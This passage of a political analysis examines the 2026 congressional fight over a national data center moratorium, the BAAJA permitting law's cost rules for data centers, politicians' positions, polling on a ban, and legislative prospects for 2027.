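Congress can move quickly in a lame-duck session when leaders want it to. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) in September. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, eight days after Hawley's post. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

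BAAJA changes several environmental laws so that companies can start building power plants, pipelines, transmission lines and mines sooner. One is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. BAAJA also limits lawsuits against projects. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called the law a major boost to the AI boom. Environmental groups objected that it would lead to more gas plants for data centers, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026).

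According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), the law also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades needed to serve them. States could use the money to lower other customers' rates, and utilities would have to report their sales to data centers separately.

Heinrich, one of the four sponsors, expects data centers to pay about $55 billion toward transmission costs over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old policy. His office took the estimate from Grid Strategies, a power consultancy. If the total cost of the lines stayed the same, other customers would save $3.5 billion a year. That would be about $26 per household if the country's roughly 135 million households received all of it, but businesses would get a share. Faster permits could save customers more by relieving power shortages, though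 that depends on how much companies build.

Rates could rise even under BAAJA, because a data center that pays for its own power and grid upgrades can still push up the price everyone pays in a market such as PJM's. But BAAJA's cost rule binds regulators, whereas states could have rejected the one in the Ratepayer Protection Act.

That makes Hawley's vote against BAAJA puzzling, because in June he had asked for less. *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reports that he urged the Senate to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act and wanted no new data centers built until it did. His November call was therefore less of a departure than it seemed, since he had already made new construction conditional on a law about costs, though a much weaker one than the guarantee his office later described.

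Either Hawley's standard became stricter between June and November, or he disliked something else in BAAJA. The permitting changes are the larger part of the law, so his vote is weak evidence of what he thinks of its cost rule. Still, given that vote, he is unlikely to accept BAAJA as his guarantee.

Hawley's vote also put him on the same side as most House Democrats, who opposed BAAJA 165 to 46. Their leaders objected to its effects on environmental reviews, tribal sovereignty and access to the courts, but opposing the bill does not necessarily mean supporting a moratorium. Oregon's two Democratic senators held up the Senate vote to seek changes, including a ban on data centers on public lands, but Republicans blocked votes on rank-and-file senators' amendments.

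### Who supports what

| Position | Politicians |
|---|---|
| National pause | Hawley, Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Pallone, McGovern, Pingree, Hamawy, Lawrence |
| State or local pauses | Warnock, Marshall |
| Cost rules without a national pause | Britt, Husted, Castor |
| Against a national pause, or no endorsement of one | Trump, Guthrie, Fetterman, Jeffries |

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, is the most important supporter of a national pause after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. He is in line to chair the committee in January. On June 24 he said that Congress should take the public's opposition seriously "with a data center moratorium" (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). A month later he threatened to pursue one if Democrats won the House, arguing that construction should halt unless the technology got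 guardrails (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Like Hawley, Pallone seems to value the pause partly as a threat.

A group of House Democrats and newly elected members demanded passage of the Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill at a November 17 event hosted by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns for a national halt. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, called for "an immediate change to the status quo", the Times Republican reported. Chellie Pingree of Maine and two incoming members, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, joined him.

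Two senators have backed only state or local moratoriums. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called for a statewide moratorium in August after visiting a proposed OpenAI site and meeting residents worried about bills and pollution. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said he would support local moratoriums, and he also criticizes tax breaks for data centers. Neither position implies support for a federal moratorium, and a senator who wants towns to decide could reasonably oppose one.

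Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, told Everett in September that the country needs neither a national moratorium nor "a data center on every corner". Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored the Senate's Ratepayer Protection Act, and some Republican senators wanted their leaders to prioritize it before the election, according to Everett (2026), in *Some Republicans push to prioritize Husted data center bill*. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026) reported that Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican in the House, proposed limiting companies' right to sue towns that reject data centers. His bill would also deny federal tax incentives to developers that don't sign a binding community benefits agreement.

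Democrats are more divided over a pause than Republicans are. Kathy Castor of Florida, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, said she understood why Pallone wanted a halt, because towns in his state kept sending him resolutions against data centers. But she didn't think Congress could "just stop everything now".

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was more guarded. On June 30 he said a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment" (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). His wording leaves him room to change his mind, and he spoke before an election in which many voters backed local restrictions.

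Republican Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, said through a spokesperson that a moratorium is "not the answer" and could slow American AI in the competition with China. The Trump administration wants more data centers but accepts some protection for ratepayers. Trump said he would have signed Husted's bill if it had passed, according to Newsweek.

### Responses to Hawley

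Republican leaders do not appear to have answered Hawley's call publicly. Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a legitimate problem, but that a national moratorium was "a blunt and economically costly response". He would instead make developers pay the added cost of power plants and transmission. Jason Williamson, who runs an AI start-up and teaches data science at the University of Virginia, told the magazine he saw room for "common sense legislation" and thought it would give Republicans a win they needed, though he did not clearly endorse a halt.

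Newsweek's list of possible allies also shows how isolated Hawley is. Of the five senators listed (Marshall, Husted, Warnock, Sanders and Richard Blumenthal), only Sanders supports a national halt. Blumenthal, Hawley's partner on the GRID Act, shares his views on who should pay but has not publicly called for a halt. Hasan drew the same distinction between a coalition that demands accountability and one "prepared to halt construction nationally".

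Hawley has more allies among conservatives outside Congress. On the day of his post, Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, told a post-election meeting that Republicans had made an "underappreciated mistake" on data centers, according to *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* (Symons, 2026). Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, reportedly spends 75 percent of his time fighting data centers and AI. Both men can influence Republican primaries, which senators worry about.

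### Public opinion on a national ban

After the midterms, Sanders posted that a majority of Americans want a data center moratorium and that Democrats "must deliver". Newsweek repeated the claim without citing a poll. The claim may be true, but opposition to a nearby data center is poor evidence for it. Pew's January survey doesn't show whether it's true either, because views on whether data centers bring jobs and tax revenue differ from views on whether Congress should ban new ones.

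Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people about a data center near their homes and 600 oppose it. If 250 of those opponents would accept the same building in another county, only 350 of them want a wider ban. Some of the other 400 might not mind the building but support a national halt because they fear AI. Asking about a local data center and asking about a national moratorium could therefore produce very different majorities.

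Poll results on a national halt would also depend on the wording of the question. A poll that described Hawley's halt as lasting "until electricity rates are protected" would probably find more support than one that mentioned lost construction jobs or China. A pollster could get a fairer result by giving respondents both arguments and asking separately about projects already under construction.

The 41 local ballot measures in November are stronger evidence of opposition than a poll, because voters were making real decisions. But a resident who voted to keep a data center out of town may be happy for another town to have it.

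### What the midterms show about voters' motives

*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports Newsweek's finding that the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose reelection. Party could explain much of this. For example, suppose 30 of 200 Republicans and 2 of 200 Democrats lose their seats for reasons unrelated to data centers. If most of the strongest supporters of data centers are Republicans, those supporters will lose more often than other lawmakers even if no voter cares about the issue. Comparing Republicans in similar districts who took different positions on data centers would be a much better test.

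Two prominent Republicans who backed pauses also lost. Mike Rogers supported a state-level pause in Michigan and lost his Senate race there. Greg Abbott lost in Texas despite freezing approvals, as Hawking (2026) noted in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had also promised a moratorium, so Texans who wanted one could vote for either candidate.

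These defeats suggest that Republicans could not avoid losses in a bad year by changing their position on data centers. They don't prove that moratoriums are unpopular, since Rogers might have lost by more without his pause, and some voters may have doubted that Abbott meant to carry out his. Williamson told Newsweek that these midterms, like every election, were about the economy. Electricity bills are part of the economy, so it is hard to separate anger at data centers from anger at prices in general.

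### Could Hawley and Sanders agree on one bill?

Hawley and Sanders could probably agree on which data centers to stop. Both the GRID Act and the Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill use a threshold of about 20 MW, and neither senator has much sympathy for large technology companies. Hawley would find it harder to support stopping projects already under construction. Amazon was building a data center in New Florence, Missouri, in November, and the Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill would send its construction workers home. Exempting projects already underway would make the bill easier for Hawley to defend in Missouri.

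Hawley and Sanders would have more trouble agreeing on when construction could resume. Hawley asks only for protection against higher rates, while Sanders also wants laws on AI safety, jobs, wealth and the environment. Hawley worries about AI himself and might accept a safety condition. Few other Republicans would vote for a halt that lasted until Congress had shared out the AI industry's wealth.

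Sanders would also have a good reason to refuse a bill with only Hawley's condition, because he would lose his means of forcing action on AI safety if a cost law ended the halt. The two sides don't agree on what a good cost law is, either. In June, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food & Water Watch urged House members to reject the Ratepayer Protection Act, the law Hawley was then demanding. Google and Microsoft supported it. Campaigners for a national halt would be unlikely to accept a law those companies support as the condition for restarting construction.

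Hawley and Sanders could avoid having to agree on conditions for ending the moratorium by setting a fixed end date. Congress could stop new projects of 20 MW or more for 12 months, exempting those already underway, while each senator tried to pass his own conditions. Construction might then resume without the guarantee Hawley wants or the new AI rules Sanders wants, but both could accept that risk if they mainly wanted leverage. Their bill would still need at least 58 other senators to end debate, and very few have shown any interest in a national halt.

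### What changes in January 2027

When Democrats take over both chambers on January 3, their leaders will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Pallone could bring a moratorium before his committee, and McGovern, if he becomes chair of the Rules Committee, could help send it to the House floor. It could still fail there, because Democrats such as Castor may vote no. Jeffries, who would probably be speaker, would also have to decide whether to hold a vote that would make his members choose between construction unions and angry residents.

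In the Senate, a majority still won't be enough, because ending debate takes 60 votes. If Democrats hold 52 seats, for example, they will need eight Republicans even if every Democrat votes yes. Hawley would be one of the eight, but Fetterman's opposition would raise the number needed to nine. Overriding a veto would take 15 Republicans, or 16 without Fetterman. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but that wouldn't help a moratorium as long as Trump, whose term ends on January 20, 2029, would veto it.

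Democrats could put a moratorium into a bill that Trump needs, such as one that funds the government, and dare him to veto it. Their leaders would risk a shutdown over a policy that divides their party. A narrower restriction would be easier to win this way. Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land. She could propose a one-year ban on the department spending money to approve data centers on that land, similar to the one Oregon's senators failed to add to BAAJA. Most data centers are on private land, so this would stop few projects.

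Hawley will be in the minority. He can still introduce a moratorium, and a Democratic chair might welcome a Republican sponsor, but he can no longer ask his own party's leaders to schedule a vote. Symons thinks Republican strategists want to turn anger over data centers against Democrats in 2028. If so, more Republicans may move toward Hawley's position, and the 15 Democratic senators who voted for BAAJA, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, will have to defend a law that helps data centers get built.
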